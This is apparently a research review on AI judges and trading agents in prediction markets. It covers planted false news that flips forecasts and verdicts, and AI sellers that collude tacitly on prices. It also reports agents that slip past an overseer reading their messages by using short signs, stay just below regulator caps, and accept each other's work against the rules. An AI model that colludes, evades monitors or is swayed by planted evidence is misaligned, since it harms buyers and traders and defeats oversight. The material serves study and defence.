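In the second part, the forecasting systems had to find the article themselves. Zhang and Stadie rebuilt two leading designs from their published descriptions. The AIA Forecaster, from the investment firm Bridgewater, has ten agents search separately and combines their forecasts. A system from xAI averages eight forecasts by its Grok model. The table gives the share of runs that found the article, followed by the share of opposing forecasts that switched.

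| | Stocks | Sports | Politics | Economic data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One search, one forecast | 17% / 33% | 23% / 16% | 33% / 31% | 28% / 30% |
| AIA Forecaster design | 88% / 33% | 88% / 22% | 98% / 63% | 89% / 46% |
| Grok design | 90% / 41% | 85% / 26% | 97% / 74% | 83% / 57% |

These second figures better indicate what an attacker could achieve, and outside politics they are well below 74%. The larger systems found the article more often because they searched more widely. They also read it alongside about 20 other passages, which weakened its effect in most models.

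The systems searched archives of only about 3,000 to 4,500 passages. On the open web, a false article would compete with far more pages, so a search might find it less often. Zhang and Stadie did not test this because it would have meant publishing false news.

### Models can't tell false news from fresh news

The models did poorly when Zhang and Stadie showed them one passage at a time and asked whether it was fabricated. They flagged 98% of the false articles but also 46% of the genuine ones. If 100 of 10,000 articles were false, the models would flag 98 of them along with more than 4,500 genuine articles, so only about 2% of the flagged articles would be false. A model's training data doesn't cover later events, and a surprising true report looks much like an invented one.

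The models did much better on an easier task, identifying the false passage 94% of the time when told that exactly one of five was false. A judge in real use wouldn't have that hint, but the result suggests that comparing articles is more useful than examining each one alone.

Some systems flagged the problem and still followed the article. In the AIA design, a supervisor model reviews the agents' forecasts. In 29% of attacked runs, the supervisor wrote that only one report described the event or that other coverage didn't mention it. But it can replace the agents' forecast only when its confidence is high, and it did so in just 10 of 300 runs.

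### Small models and trading agents

Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, found a similar effect with a much larger archive of 17.4 million news articles. They tested three forecasters built on small open models, using 500 settled questions. One false article moved 56% of opposing forecasts across the 50% line, and ten articles moved 89%. Rerunning the main forecaster without an attack moved 12%.

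Balanced articles on the same topics also moved some forecasts, so Lu and Zhang used them as a baseline. Five false articles raised the share of opposing forecasts that moved by 41 to 54 percentage points above that baseline. One forecaster gave a 15% chance that the cryptocurrency company Tether would become insolvent in 2025, and 95% after reading five false reports.

The articles also had almost exactly the same effect on the forecasters whether they carried the name of a major news agency or that of an obscure website. But these forecasters were weak even without an attack. They scored worse than a rule that gave every question a 15% chance of Yes, which was the share of questions that actually resolved Yes.

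A trading agent can turn a false report directly into an order. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena (2026) gave short fabricated news items to an agent that decided whether to buy, sell or hold 15 US stocks. The items changed 62% of its decisions, while text telling the agent to ignore its instructions changed only 14%. With no added text, none of 150 repeated decisions changed.

The main agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, an old and inexpensive model, but false reports also worked on larger models. The strongest type changed 93% of GPT-4o's decisions, and GPT-5 did no better. The agent responded more to how credible a report looked than to what it claimed. When Wang and Saxena removed the signs of credibility from one report and kept the claim, its success rate fell from 100% to zero.

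Most of the false items in the agent's context appeared under a label that marked them as adversarial. One safety-tuned model ignored all the labelled items but changed 46% of its decisions when the same items appeared unlabelled among real news. A company that tests its judge only with labelled fakes could therefore wrongly conclude that the judge is safe.

Wang and Saxena counted any change in the action or the number of shares as a success, even changes the attacker might not have wanted. In a separate test based on realistic events, 87% of the changed decisions went in the intended direction.

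### Why average accuracy hides the harm

In Zhang and Stadie's test, the attack didn't lower the average accuracy of the stock forecasts, which was 48% without the false article and 52% with it, a difference that chance could explain. But the average combines two large changes in opposite directions.

| | Questions | Accuracy without the article | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The article pointed the right way | 96 | 45.6% | 86.0% |
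| The article pointed the wrong way | 87 | 50.4% | 14.9% |

The forecaster's average accuracy with the article is (96 × 86.0% + 87 × 14.9%)/183 = 52.2%. The attacker chose each direction without knowing the result and was right about half the time, so the forecaster, which now mostly repeated the attacker's guess, was also right about half the time. Someone who traded on its forecasts would in effect have been making the attacker's bets.

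A standard score can improve under attack. Lu and Zhang used the Brier score, the squared difference between a forecast and the result, where lower is better. When they planted five articles per question that all argued for No, their best forecaster's score improved slightly, from 0.184 to 0.177. Only 15% of the questions resolved to Yes, so pushing every forecast toward No helped more often than it hurt. The same articles moved 65% of the forecasts that had leaned toward Yes.

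For a judge, the gains and losses in accuracy wouldn't cancel out. If a judge is already right 95% of the time, articles that point to the correct verdict can raise its accuracy by at most five percentage points, while articles that point to a wrong one can lower it by far more. A trader who wants a false verdict will also plant only articles that support it.

But the harm could be hard to see, because attacks would be rare. Suppose traders attack 20 of a judge's 10,000 markets. The judge would have settled 19 of those correctly, and the attack succeeds in 74% of the 19. That adds 14 false verdicts and lowers the judge's accuracy from 95% to about 94.9%. A quarterly accuracy report would show almost no change, even if these were the markets with the most money at stake.

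### From forecasters to judges

All three studies tested systems that predict future events or trade on them. A judge usually has to determine whether something has already happened, which changes the attacker's task in several ways.

A judge will often find evidence besides the false article, such as a government denial or newspaper reports of what really took place. Zhang and Stadie tested something close to this by adding a second false article that argued the opposite of the first. The share of forecasts that followed the attacker fell from 86% to 44%. When they instead added a genuine article that did not argue the opposite, the share was 87%.

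When the true answer is No, there may be no evidence to contradict a false report. Newspapers report that two countries have signed a treaty, but they rarely report every day that the countries haven't. A false report of a signing might then be the only article that seems to answer the question. A false Yes is therefore probably easier to plant than a false No, especially in niche markets with little press coverage.

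An attacker can also make a bolder claim to a judge than to a forecaster. Zhang and Stadie's articles on market questions could not state the result, so the forecaster had to draw its own conclusion. A false report aimed at a judge could state that the event took place. A forecaster might be suspicious of such a claim before the deadline, but a judge that reads it afterwards is looking for that kind of statement.

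Finally, a judge can decline to answer, as in CruxBench, while the forecasters had to give a number. Even when the forecasters noticed that two articles conflicted, none of their explanations expressed doubt about the direction, so a judge may need an explicit rule for conflicting reports.

Some of these differences suggest a judge would fail more often than 74% of the time and others suggest less often, so the figure is not an estimate of a judge's failure rate. The false passages that Becker and colleagues gave to panels come closer to a test of judging, but the questions were general rather than about recent news. For a direct test, researchers could take settled market questions, add a false report of the opposite result to the articles available at settlement, and count how many verdicts change. They should test questions with heavy and light news coverage separately.

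### One article can move both the price and the verdict

In the earlier examples, the attacker lost money whenever the judge got the answer right. A false article can remove much of that risk if trading agents read it too, because the attacker can sell some shares before settlement.

Suppose an attacker buys n shares at price q and spends c on a false report. Trading agents find it and push the price up to r. The attacker sells a fraction f of the shares at that price and keeps the rest until the verdict, which is false with probability p. The expected profit is

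n(f × r + (1 − f) × p − q) − c.

The attacker pays $1,000 for 50,000 Yes shares at 2 cents each, plus perhaps $500 for the report. If the price rises to 20 cents, selling a fifth of the shares brings in $2,000. The attacker has then made $500 whatever the judge decides and still holds 40,000 shares. If the judge has a 20% chance of believing the report, the total expected profit is $8,500.

This depends on finding buyers for 10,000 shares at an average of 20 cents. Agents might buy more readily than people would. In Wang and Saxena's test, when a fabricated news item succeeded, the agent committed an average of about $16,000 of its $20,000. Many agents that read the same news and run on similar models would probably buy at the same time.

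The higher price can also mislead a judge that finds the betting odds online. UMA's Truth Bot compares its answers with live prices, but the two could agree because both depend on the same article. Journalists might also report the price jump, giving the judge a second source with no independent information.

### Which safeguards would have worked

A market operator can limit the judge to named sources, require several sources to agree, check where a document came from, or wait before settling. The table applies each measure to the two incidents with false evidence and to a single false news article.

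| Safeguard | War map | Paris sensor | False news article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only named sources count | No help, since the map was the named source | No help, for the same reason | Works unless a named source repeats it |
| Several sources must agree | Would probably have worked | Would have worked | Works unless other outlets copy it |
| Check of a document's origin | No help, since the edit was on the real site | No help, since the reading came from the real sensor | Works only against impersonation |
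| One-day delay | Would have worked | Only with a rule for bad readings | Works if someone exposes it in time |

Naming the sources in advance is the easiest measure, and it prevents an attacker from swaying the outcome just by publishing a false story on a new website. But it also reveals which sources to alter, and the organizations that run them may have no interest in protecting a betting market. ISW, for example, told 404 Media that it "strenuously objects" to the use of its maps for betting.

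When a judge uses several sources, the result can depend on how it combines them. If two of three Paris stations are correct, a false jump of 5°C at the third doesn't change the median, but it raises the average by 1.7°C, enough to change which one-degree contract pays. News is harder to combine because ten websites may all repeat one false report. A judge should count the original reports, not the pages that repeat them.

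A judge that requires three independent reports would avoid many planted stories, but it would also miss more true events like the one in the Glen Powell case, which none of the ten sources reported. When it finds only one report, it could ask a person instead of concluding that the answer is No.

Lu and Zhang's results show why a judge needs to verify a document's origin. A list of 2,000 approved publishers reduced the attack's effect to the level of random variation, with 14% of opposing forecasts moving. When the false articles carried the names of approved publishers, 77% moved. The list works only if the system confirms who published each article, for example with a digital signature or a verified web address. Even then, an approved channel can carry a false statement. Zhang and Stadie cite a fake Walmart press release that went out through a commercial news wire in 2021 and raised the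 price of the cryptocurrency Litecoin by about 30% before the company denied it.

Zhang and Stadie also tested two software defences. In one, a model removes any passage it considers fabricated. In the other, the system makes eight forecasts, each from a different part of the archive so that one article can affect only one forecast, and reports the median.

| Defence | Opposing forecasts that switch, one false article | With a stronger attack | Main drawback |
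|---|---|---|---|
| Remove suspicious passages | 23%, down from 74% | 32% when a real article contains one false fact | Discards 34% of genuine passages |
| Split the archive | 14%, down from 82% | 38% with four articles | Needs control of the archive |
| Both together | 11% | 18% with sixteen altered copies | Discards 39% of genuine passages and needs 48 model calls instead of one |

About 9% of opposing forecasts switch even without an attack, so the combination of splitting and filtering stops almost all the damage from one article. But a judge that searches the open web can't split the web into parts, so it can use only the filter.

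Adding agents doesn't reliably help either. In Wang and Saxena's test, false items still changed 74% of decisions when agents debated, but only 9% when they worked in a hierarchy. This fits the earlier evidence that judges who talk to each other can spread a mistake.

### What waiting costs

Waiting until the next day to settle the market would have prevented the false verdict on Myrnohrad, since the false advance had disappeared from the map by morning. At an interest rate of 5% a year, holding $1.3 million for one more day costs traders about $180 in total, though some would also miss the chance to use the money for other bets. ISW has since made such a rule easier to write by marking its map with one note while staff are editing it and another when the day's changes are final. A market could wait for the final version before settling.

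A delay is useful only if someone checks the evidence and the rules allow the judge to act on the result. In Paris, observers noticed the first jump within hours, but the contract depended on the recorded reading. It would have needed another rule, such as using a nearby station's reading when the two differ by more than 3°C.

Delay could also give an attacker time to plant more articles or sell shares at the inflated price. Operators could reduce this risk by judging from documents published before a fixed time and using later ones only to correct the earlier ones. A day's wait would make little sense for a five-minute Bitcoin contract, but the 60-second average served a similar purpose.

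### The US rule on contracts that are easy to manipulate

US law already requires exchanges regulated by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) to list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". This rule is Core Principle 3 of the Commodity Exchange Act, and CFTC staff reaffirmed it for event contracts in 2026, as Dai and colleagues note. Exchanges must also monitor trading in real time, according to Katten's *Game Plan or Game Changer*.

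The exchanges apply the standard first. The Block's *CFTC unveils sweeping rule proposal for fast-growing prediction markets* reports that CFTC guidance from March 2026 calls them the front-line regulators for it. This creates a conflict of interest, because an exchange would earn fees from the contracts it is supposed to reject.

On June 12, 2026, the CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026) proposed changes to a separate test of whether a contract is contrary to the public interest. The proposal would replace a ban on five kinds of event contract with a case-by-case review. According to Cahill's *CFTC Event Contract Proposal Outlines the Way Ahead for Prediction Markets* (2026), it favours sports contracts on aggregate results, such as a final score, over those that depend on one person's actions. The public could comment until July 27.

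In September the CFTC warned exchanges about "mention markets", in which people bet on whether someone will say certain words, meet someone or attend an event. Exchanges must address the higher risk of manipulation before listing these contracts, according to Law360's *CFTC Warns Prediction Platforms Of 'Mention Market' Risks*. A speaker who can decide the result alone is a single point of weakness, like the Paris sensor.

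The manipulation standard remained in force in late 2026, but it doesn't protect traders everywhere. The Paris bets took place on Polymarket's overseas exchange, which NPR describes as unregulated. Contracts on asset prices are also spreading to regulated American exchanges. Kalshi added fifteen-minute contracts on gold and silver in August 2026, and the US securities regulator has approved similar yes-or-no options on stock indexes at Nasdaq and Cboe. The results for Bitcoin suggest that how easy these contracts are to manipulate will depend largely on how long they run and how the final price is calculated.

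For a contract with an LLM judge, the standard would also have to cover what the judge reads. Before listing such a contract, an exchange could add unlabelled false reports to a private copy of the judge's sources and measure how many verdicts change. It would need to repeat the test whenever it changed the model, the search tool or the list of sources.

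## Trading agents that collude without an agreement

A trader who plants evidence acts alone to deceive an honest judge. Agents that deal with each other repeatedly can also profit through tacit collusion, which needs no agreement. Economists have mostly studied this among rival sellers, whose customers pay higher prices as a result, but a trader and a judge who deal with each other repeatedly could also collude tacitly.

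In all the studies in this section, payments followed automatically from prices, bids or quantities, and no judge decided an outcome that others had bet on. Three experiments included a supervisor. One had a language model that scored sellers' messages, another had a regulator that could block prices, and the third had a fixed program that fined firms.

### How the threat of retaliation keeps prices high

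Suppose two sellers each earn $10 a day if both charge a high price and $6 if both charge the competitive price. A seller who undercuts the other earns $15 that day. Each would undercut if they competed only once, but when they compete every day, the other can respond by charging the competitive price from then on. Undercutting then gains $5 on the first day and loses $4 on every later day.

Which matters more depends on patience. Let δ be what a dollar earned tomorrow is worth today. Keeping the price high forever is worth 10/(1 − δ), and undercutting is worth 15 + 6δ/(1 − δ). The high price is the better choice when

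δ ≥ (15 − 10)/(15 − 6) = 5/9, or about 0.56.

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, give the general condition for collusion to last. Each seller's patience, δ, must be at least the one-day gain from undercutting divided by the difference between the undercutting profit and the competitive profit. δ also depends on the chance that the sellers will meet again. If there is a 50% chance that today is the last day, δ can't exceed 0.5 and the arrangement fails. It also fails if both sellers know which day is the last, since nobody can retaliate afterwards.

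A seller can retaliate against a rival's price cut only if it notices the cut. If it notices only a fraction ρ of cuts, the threshold in this example becomes 5/(5 + 4ρ), which is 0.71 when the seller notices half of them and 0.93 when it notices one in ten. Collusion is therefore easier when sellers can readily see each other's prices.

When the threat works, neither seller has to carry it out, so the record shows only that both charged a steady high price, which could have other causes.

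### High prices without a threat

*The Invisible Handshake* (Foscari, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2025) models a market with a maker, who sets how strongly each trade moves the price, and a taker, who decides how much to trade. Both own some of the asset and value it at the current price. Each side's expected gain in a round equals the expected price change multiplied by its holding. If the maker holds 600 shares and the taker 400, a 10-cent rise adds $60 to the maker's portfolio and $40 to the taker's, even if the asset itself hasn't improved.

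Both sides therefore gain when buying pushes the price up and selling barely moves it down. Foscari and colleagues prove that agents reach this state by repeatedly adjusting their behaviour in whichever direction raises their own wealth. They reach it even if they care only about the next round, so fear of retaliation can't be the cause. The title of an earlier workshop version used the term "tacit collusion" for this result, but the revised paper uses "persistent overpricing".

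The model predicts no such effect in a prediction market. Every Yes share has a matching No share, so a price rise transfers money from one side to the other, and the two sides have no common interest in it. Traders who all hold Yes do share an interest in a price rise, as does a judge who holds Yes. The model doesn't cover these cases because it treats each side of the market as one agent and doesn't include a verdict.

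Trading programs can also limit their trading because of how they learn. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) studied this in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*. Their traders know an asset's value and use Q-learning, in which a program estimates by trial and error how much each action earns and increasingly repeats the best one. A large order earns more if the price doesn't change, but it also moves the price against the trader, so informed traders as a group earn more when they all place smaller orders.

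*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) reports that Dou and colleagues found two reasons why trading programs hold back from aggressive trading. When random trading by others is light, the programs can detect each other's aggressive orders from the price and punish them. When random trading is heavy, an aggressive order sometimes loses money through bad luck. The program then stops placing such orders and never learns that they were profitable on average. Each program becomes cautious independently, and they all earn more than they would under competition.

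Tran and Yu repeated the experiment and forced one trader to place a larger order. In the main version, the traders had moved 86% of the way from competing to acting as a cartel, a group that shares the profit a monopolist would make. Yet the rival didn't react, and the larger order was profitable. Traders built to ignore the future restrained their orders even more. With less random trading, the rival did react, but too weakly to make the larger order unprofitable.

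The remedy for collusion depends on its cause. Hiding agents' actions from their rivals weakens the threat of punishment but doesn't correct a learning error. In Tran and Yu's test, the programs stopped trading too cautiously once they also learned from orders they didn't place. That fix wouldn't stop agents that punish each other on purpose.

### Forcing an agent to cheat

*AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) warns that high profits alone do not establish tacit collusion. Tran and Yu test directly for the threat that a rival will retaliate against a price cut. They copy a running market and, in the copy, cut one seller's price for a single period. They keep everything else the same, including the random numbers used to generate the models' answers. If both sellers charge 1.81 and one price is cut to 1.63, a rival that fully matches the cut will also charge 1.63 in the next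 period.

When one seller cuts its price, even an honest competitor would lower its own price by 29% to 44% of that cut, because that is the most profitable reply. Tran and Yu therefore count a response as enforcement only if it exceeds this amount and the cut loses money for the seller who made it.

They trained a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, against different rivals and then paired it with a copy of itself.

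| Trained against | Price with its own copy | Response to a 10% cut | Does the cut pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own copies | Near competitive | None | Not clearly |
| A rival that copies its last price | About twice cost | None | Yes |
| A rival that often undercuts | About twice cost | Matches it in full | No, in 4 of 9 training runs |

The pairs in the last two rows charge almost the same prices and earn about 1.5 times the competitive profit, so no study of prices or profits could distinguish them. The model in the middle row has learned to avoid price cuts that could bring retaliation, but it never retaliates itself, so a newcomer could undercut it safely. Even the matching pairs enforce high prices only weakly, since price cuts of up to 5% are still profitable.

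Tran and Yu prompted nine models to set prices, without training them, and only GPT-5.2 retaliated. It matched price cuts in full but reached cartel-like prices in just two of eight sessions. Several other models wrote about price wars but never started one. An agent's reasoning can also mislead in the opposite direction. In *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026), GPT-5's stated reasoning closely matched what drove its prices, but the prices still stayed above the competitive level.

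These tests cover a few models in two simple markets. The trained models had at most 4 billion parameters, and larger ones might learn to punish more reliably.

### Language models as auction sellers

An early study, *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), found that pricing agents with ordinary instructions quickly reached prices above the competitive level, partly because they avoided price wars. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) added buyers that were also language models. Five sellers and five buyers traded metal for 30 rounds. Each unit cost sellers $80 and was worth $100 to buyers, so the competitive price was $90.

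In most sessions, the sellers could message each other. In some of these, another model read the messages and scored them for collusion. After giving the highest score, it limited all sellers to five-character messages. Some sellers also received a note from their chief executive threatening to shut them down if they didn't keep their profit margins healthy.

| GPT-4.1 sellers | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit |
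|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 |
| Messages and overseer | $86.24 | $365 |
| Messages and pressure from the chief executive | $96.26 | $378 |
| Messages, overseer and pressure | $96.16 | $450 |

Only the first row tests collusion without communication. Sellers who couldn't exchange messages mostly failed to collude, and after about ten rounds they stopped asking for more than the competitive price. When sellers could exchange messages, they discussed prices openly, which is explicit collusion, and their asking prices rose and moved closer together.

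The higher prices didn't increase the sellers' profits. Buyers refused many of the offers, so there were fewer trades: the profits imply roughly 80 without messages and 43 with them. With only ten sessions per condition, the difference in profit could be due to chance, but there is no sign that coordination helped the sellers. Buyers still lost out, through higher prices and missed trades.

The overseer lowered prices when there was no pressure but had almost no effect under pressure. It read only messages, so a seller could keep its price high without breaking any rule the overseer could check. Sellers limited to five characters sent signs such as "~" and "↓", apparently to suggest holding or lowering the price. The price of $96 doesn't prove collusion, because each seller might just have been following the instruction to protect its margins.

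### What makes collusion break down

Sellers in real markets differ more than copies of one model do. Keppo and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a mid-sized reasoning model, to test how much such differences matter. The sellers set prices for up to 1,000 rounds, and each row below averages ten runs. For two sellers, the competitive price was $1.47 and the monopoly price was $1.92.

| Sellers | Average price | Above $1.47 |
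|---|---|---|
| Two patient models | $1.80 | 22% |
| One patient, one told to ignore the future | $1.62 | 10% |
| One sees the rival's past prices, one doesn't | $1.58 | 7% |
| A language model and a Q-learning program | $1.58 | 8% |
| A larger and a smaller model | $1.78 | 21% |
| Three patient models | $2.00 | 36% |
| Four patient models | $1.63 | 11% |
| Five patient models | $1.51 | 3% |

Differences in patience and information weakened collusion, as the formula predicts. The formula also predicts that collusion disappears when one seller ignores the future, because that seller has no reason to fear retaliation. But prices in that case stayed 10% above the competitive level, so something other than the threat of retaliation was probably keeping them high.

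A difference in size between the models didn't help prevent collusion, because the smaller model learned to follow the larger one's price. Other evidence suggests that using different language models is a weak safeguard. In Agrawal and colleagues' auctions, a mix of GPT-4.1 and Claude sellers made slightly more profit than sellers that all used the same model, though the difference was within the margin of error.

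The percentages for three or more sellers are too low because they still use the competitive price for two. Under the study's demand formula, the competitive price for five sellers is about $1.31, so their $1.51 is about 15% above it, not 3%. For three sellers, the competitive price is about $1.37, so their $2.00 is about 46% above it and exactly at the monopoly price. Adding a fifth seller kept prices from settling but didn't bring them down to the competitive level.

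Collusion was also less fragile with a newer model. Two patient copies of GPT-5-mini charged 57% above the competitive price. Making one copy impatient reduced this markup only to 36%, and hiding the rival's prices from one copy reduced it to 42%. Each result comes from five runs.

### Logging, revision and veto

A supervisor can also act on the prices themselves. Anto and Vazquez (2026), in *Oversight is Not Compliance*, compared three approaches in a market with two sellers. The regulator either only logged the prices, asked an agent once to revise its price, or vetoed the price.

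| Model | Effect on prices | How its notes treated the regulator's price cap |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Veto brought them to the competitive level | As something it had discovered about the market |
| DeepSeek-Chat V3 | Revision took them past the competitive level | As a target to overshoot |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Stayed too high under all three | As a wall to stay just below |

On average, a veto lowered prices about twice as much as a request to revise. But a veto was the wrong choice for DeepSeek, and none of the methods worked on GPT-5.4 mini. An agent can comply with every ruling by staying just below a cap, so the cap has to be set at the right level.

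The agents also kept private notes, gave public reasons for their prices, and filled in a form that asked them to disclose their strategy. The form was the clearest of the three, but none reliably showed how an agent understood the rule. A regulator would need to test each model separately, and probably again after each update.

### An enforced rule and a written one

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) compared a written ban on collusion with a rule backed by fines. They used a Cournot market, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Two firms make the same two products, and each can make one of them more cheaply. The firms can collude by dividing the market, each leaving one product to the other.

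In a 2024 experiment by Lin and colleagues, which this study follows, each product sells for $100 minus 50 cents for every unit on the market. Each firm makes one product for $40 a unit and the other for $50. If the firms compete, the price is about $63 and each earns $1,444 a round. If they divide the market, the price is $70 and each earns $1,800. A firm that cheats by selling some of the other firm's product gains $200 for one round and then loses $356 in every later round. By the earlier formula, any δ above 0.36 can sustain the arrangement.

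Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran the market 90 times under each of three conditions, with GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in same-model and mixed pairs. The first condition had no rule. In the second, each firm's prompt contained a fixed text that forbade collusion and market division. In the third, a program checked the firms' output each round against set thresholds and issued warnings, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of the round's profit, and finally a suspension. Firms that returned to competitive behaviour could earn credits against their fines.

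| | No rule | Written ban | Enforced rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score (0 to 4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe market division | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Average total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

The enforced rule lowered the score for all six pairs of models. The written ban had no consistent effect. It lowered the score for two copies of Grok-4 Fast from 3.20 to 2.40 but raised it for two copies of GPT-5 Mini from 2.93 to 3.60. Mixed pairs colluded about as much as same-model pairs.

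Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues explain the difference by comparing the expected penalty with the extra profit from colluding. A penalty S, received with probability p, deters collusion if pS is at least as large as that profit. In the example, the extra profit is $356 and a 35% fine takes $630, so the program must catch collusion in at least 56% of rounds. With a 75% fine, catching it in 26% of rounds is enough. A written ban without a penalty has S = 0, so it works only if the model follows it for some other reason.

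The size of the improvement is less certain than the table suggests. The collusion score uses the same measures of concentration and specialization that trigger the fines. Each round, the program also told firms which kinds of behaviour it was monitoring and how to recover their good standing, so they could have learned to change their results on those measures without competing much harder. Profits also fell, but partly because of the fines. The prices buyers paid would be better evidence, since the program didn't act on them directly.

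Written instructions sometimes work. When Keppo and colleagues told two patient copies of GPT-5-mini to avoid collusion, prices went from 57% above the competitive level to 29% below it, close to cost. The same model had become more collusive under the written ban in the Cournot market. The wording differed, and avoiding collusion on a single price may be easier to understand than avoiding it when each firm has a natural specialty. Selling almost at cost suggests that the model overreacted. An operator could try a written ban first because it is easy to add, but would have to measure its effect in the actual market.

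### What one bidder's record can't show

Regulators often look for collusion by checking whether prices are too high or, in a single-item auction, whether bids are too low. Bidders can sometimes collude without changing either. Suppose two bidders each bid $10 or $12 with equal chance, and the seller receives the higher bid.

| Bids | Seller receives | Chance if independent | Chance if they always match |
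|---|---|---|---|
| $10 and $10 | $10 | 25% | 50% |
| $10 and $12 | $12 | 50% | 0% |
| $12 and $12 | $12 | 25% | 50% |
| Average received | | $11.50 | $11.00 |

Matching costs the seller 50 cents per auction, but each bidder still bids $10 half the time and $12 half the time, in an unpredictable order. Nobody could detect the matching from one bidder's record alone, however long, but comparing the two records would reveal it quickly, since independent bidders would match ten times in a row only once in 1,024 tries.

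*Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves the general result that if bidders coordinate only through a shared random signal that changes every round, each bidder's own history has exactly the same statistical pattern as honest bidding. Any test of a single bidder's history therefore flags a colluding bidder no more often than an honest one. If the signal carries over from one round to the next, it leaves a pattern in each bidder's history that a test can find.

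Bidders could create such a signal by agreeing once on a secret key and applying it to each auction's public number, with no further messages. But two firms' bids might also match by accident if the firms use the same language model. Xu and colleagues tested this with 20 models from 19 developers, each with three prompts. They removed the part of each bid that public information about the order could explain, then measured the correlation of what was left.

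Two copies of the same model had an average correlation of 0.053, and different models had almost none. The correlation between copies is real but far from the perfect matching in the example, so a seller would lose little. It disappeared at higher temperatures, which make a model's output more random.

These numbers are much lower than the error correlations of 0.4 to 0.7 that Kota and Begin and colleagues found among models answering questions. Models answering a factual question are all looking for the same answer and can make the same mistakes, whereas an auction has no single correct bid. Honest judges will therefore tend to agree far more than honest bidders, so agreement between judges is weaker evidence of collusion.

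### Why joint records still produce false alarms

Comparing bidders with each other only partly solves the problem, because honest bidders can also behave alike. Xu and colleagues examined 24 days of auctions in which 39 bidders competed to assemble blocks of transactions for the Ethereum blockchain. These bidders don't run on language models. Even after they removed accounts known to share an operator, a test would need a correlation threshold between 0.50 and 0.81 to keep its false-alarm rate at 5%, depending on how strictly they cleaned the data.

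More data wouldn't lower this threshold, because it would make the estimate of each pair's correlation more precise without making honest pairs any less alike. Xu and colleagues estimate that five colluding bidders could take 4.6% of the seller's revenue while staying at the lower threshold.

The most suspicious pairs in the data were accounts that one company legally ran under several names. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend counting independent decision-makers instead of trying to prove a conspiracy. When they grouped 40 bidding accounts by operator, only 23 bidders remained, and a standard measure of market concentration more than tripled. A prediction market could similarly group wallets by operator, or AI judges by underlying model.

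### Comparing verdicts with positions

The auction example suggests how to look for a judge who favours a trader, though this is an inference that nobody has tested with AI judges. Suppose a judge settles 1,000 questions and gets 50 wrong, and a trader has bet on 200 of the questions. The trader would make money from a wrong verdict on 100 of those bets and lose money from one on the other 100.

| Effect of a false verdict on the trader | Questions | Errors by an honest judge | Errors by a judge who favours the trader |
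|---|---|---|---|
| Gains | 100 | 5 | 10 |
| Loses | 100 | 5 | 0 |
| None | 800 | 40 | 40 |
| Total | 1,000 | 50 | 50 |

Both judges have an error rate of 5%, even on the trader's own questions, so the operator can tell them apart only by comparing their verdicts with the trader's positions. If errors were unrelated to positions, the chance that all ten errors would help the trader would be about 1 in 1,000. Finding that pattern is strong evidence against a trader whom the operator already suspected. But an operator that checked 1,000 such traders would expect to find about one who was helped by all ten errors by chance.

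The comparison must use error rates, not just counts, because a trader who mostly buys long shots would gain from a false verdict in nearly every market. Almost every error would help that trader even if the judge were honest. The operator also needs someone with no bets to establish the true answers, or it can't tell which verdicts were false.

A suspicious pattern still wouldn't prove collusion. A trader who runs a copy of the judge's model can predict its mistakes and bet on them, which would produce the same right-hand column. To tell prediction from collusion, the operator can replay the cases with the positions swapped, as in the neutrality test described earlier. Like Tran and Yu's forced price cut, this changes one thing so that the operator can observe the response. If the verdicts stay the same, the trader was probably predicting the judge, and the operator should change the judge's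 model instead of looking for collusion. Monitors that read an agent's messages or internal activity could provide separate evidence.

A replay could miss a favour that depends on the relationship between the judge and the trader. A judge might rule for a trader today because that trader, acting as a judge elsewhere, will return the favour. To catch this, the replay would have to include the judge's memory of past dealings as well as the positions.

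Under the patience formula, rotating judges should make such favours less valuable. With the two sellers' payoffs, the exchange can be sustained only if δ between meetings is at least 0.56. If δ is 0.95 per round and the operator picks one of ten judges at random each round, a given judge and trader meet every ten rounds on average, and their δ between meetings falls to 0.66, which is still high enough. With 20 judges it falls to 0.49, which is too low. The calculation assumes that only the cheated partner retaliates and that the judges are separate agents responding to incentives. But copies of one model might share what they remember about a trader, and a learned habit of leniency might persist after partners change.

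## Two agents that check each other's work

Rotating judges ends an exchange of favours only if a judge stops being lenient when the partner changes. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) tested whether language models do this. While a reward was on offer, pairs of agents that checked each other's work began to accept it against the rules. Cahyono then stopped the reward, replaced one agent or erased part of the agents' memory, and counted how often the agents kept accepting work against the rules. Nobody bet on the verdicts, but each agent's score depended partly on the other's verdict, as it might if two AI judges reviewed each other's settlements.

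### A rule the agents could not follow

The experiment reuses a game by Shi and colleagues, who found collusion in 94% of runs across ten models, by Cahyono's account. Two agents called Alice and Bob play a series of episodes, each with four steps:

1. Each agent gets its own Python function and a description of what the function should do. It writes and runs tests, then records whether the function has a bug.
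2. The agents send each other two messages of up to 200 characters.
3. Each agent accepts or rejects the other's work.
4. Each agent sees its reward, learns which verdicts were right and writes a private note about why.

The rules require an agent to base its verdict on its partner's complete log of tests and other tool calls. These logs are 2,000 to 24,000 characters long and never fit into the messages, so an agent can follow the rules only by rejecting everything.

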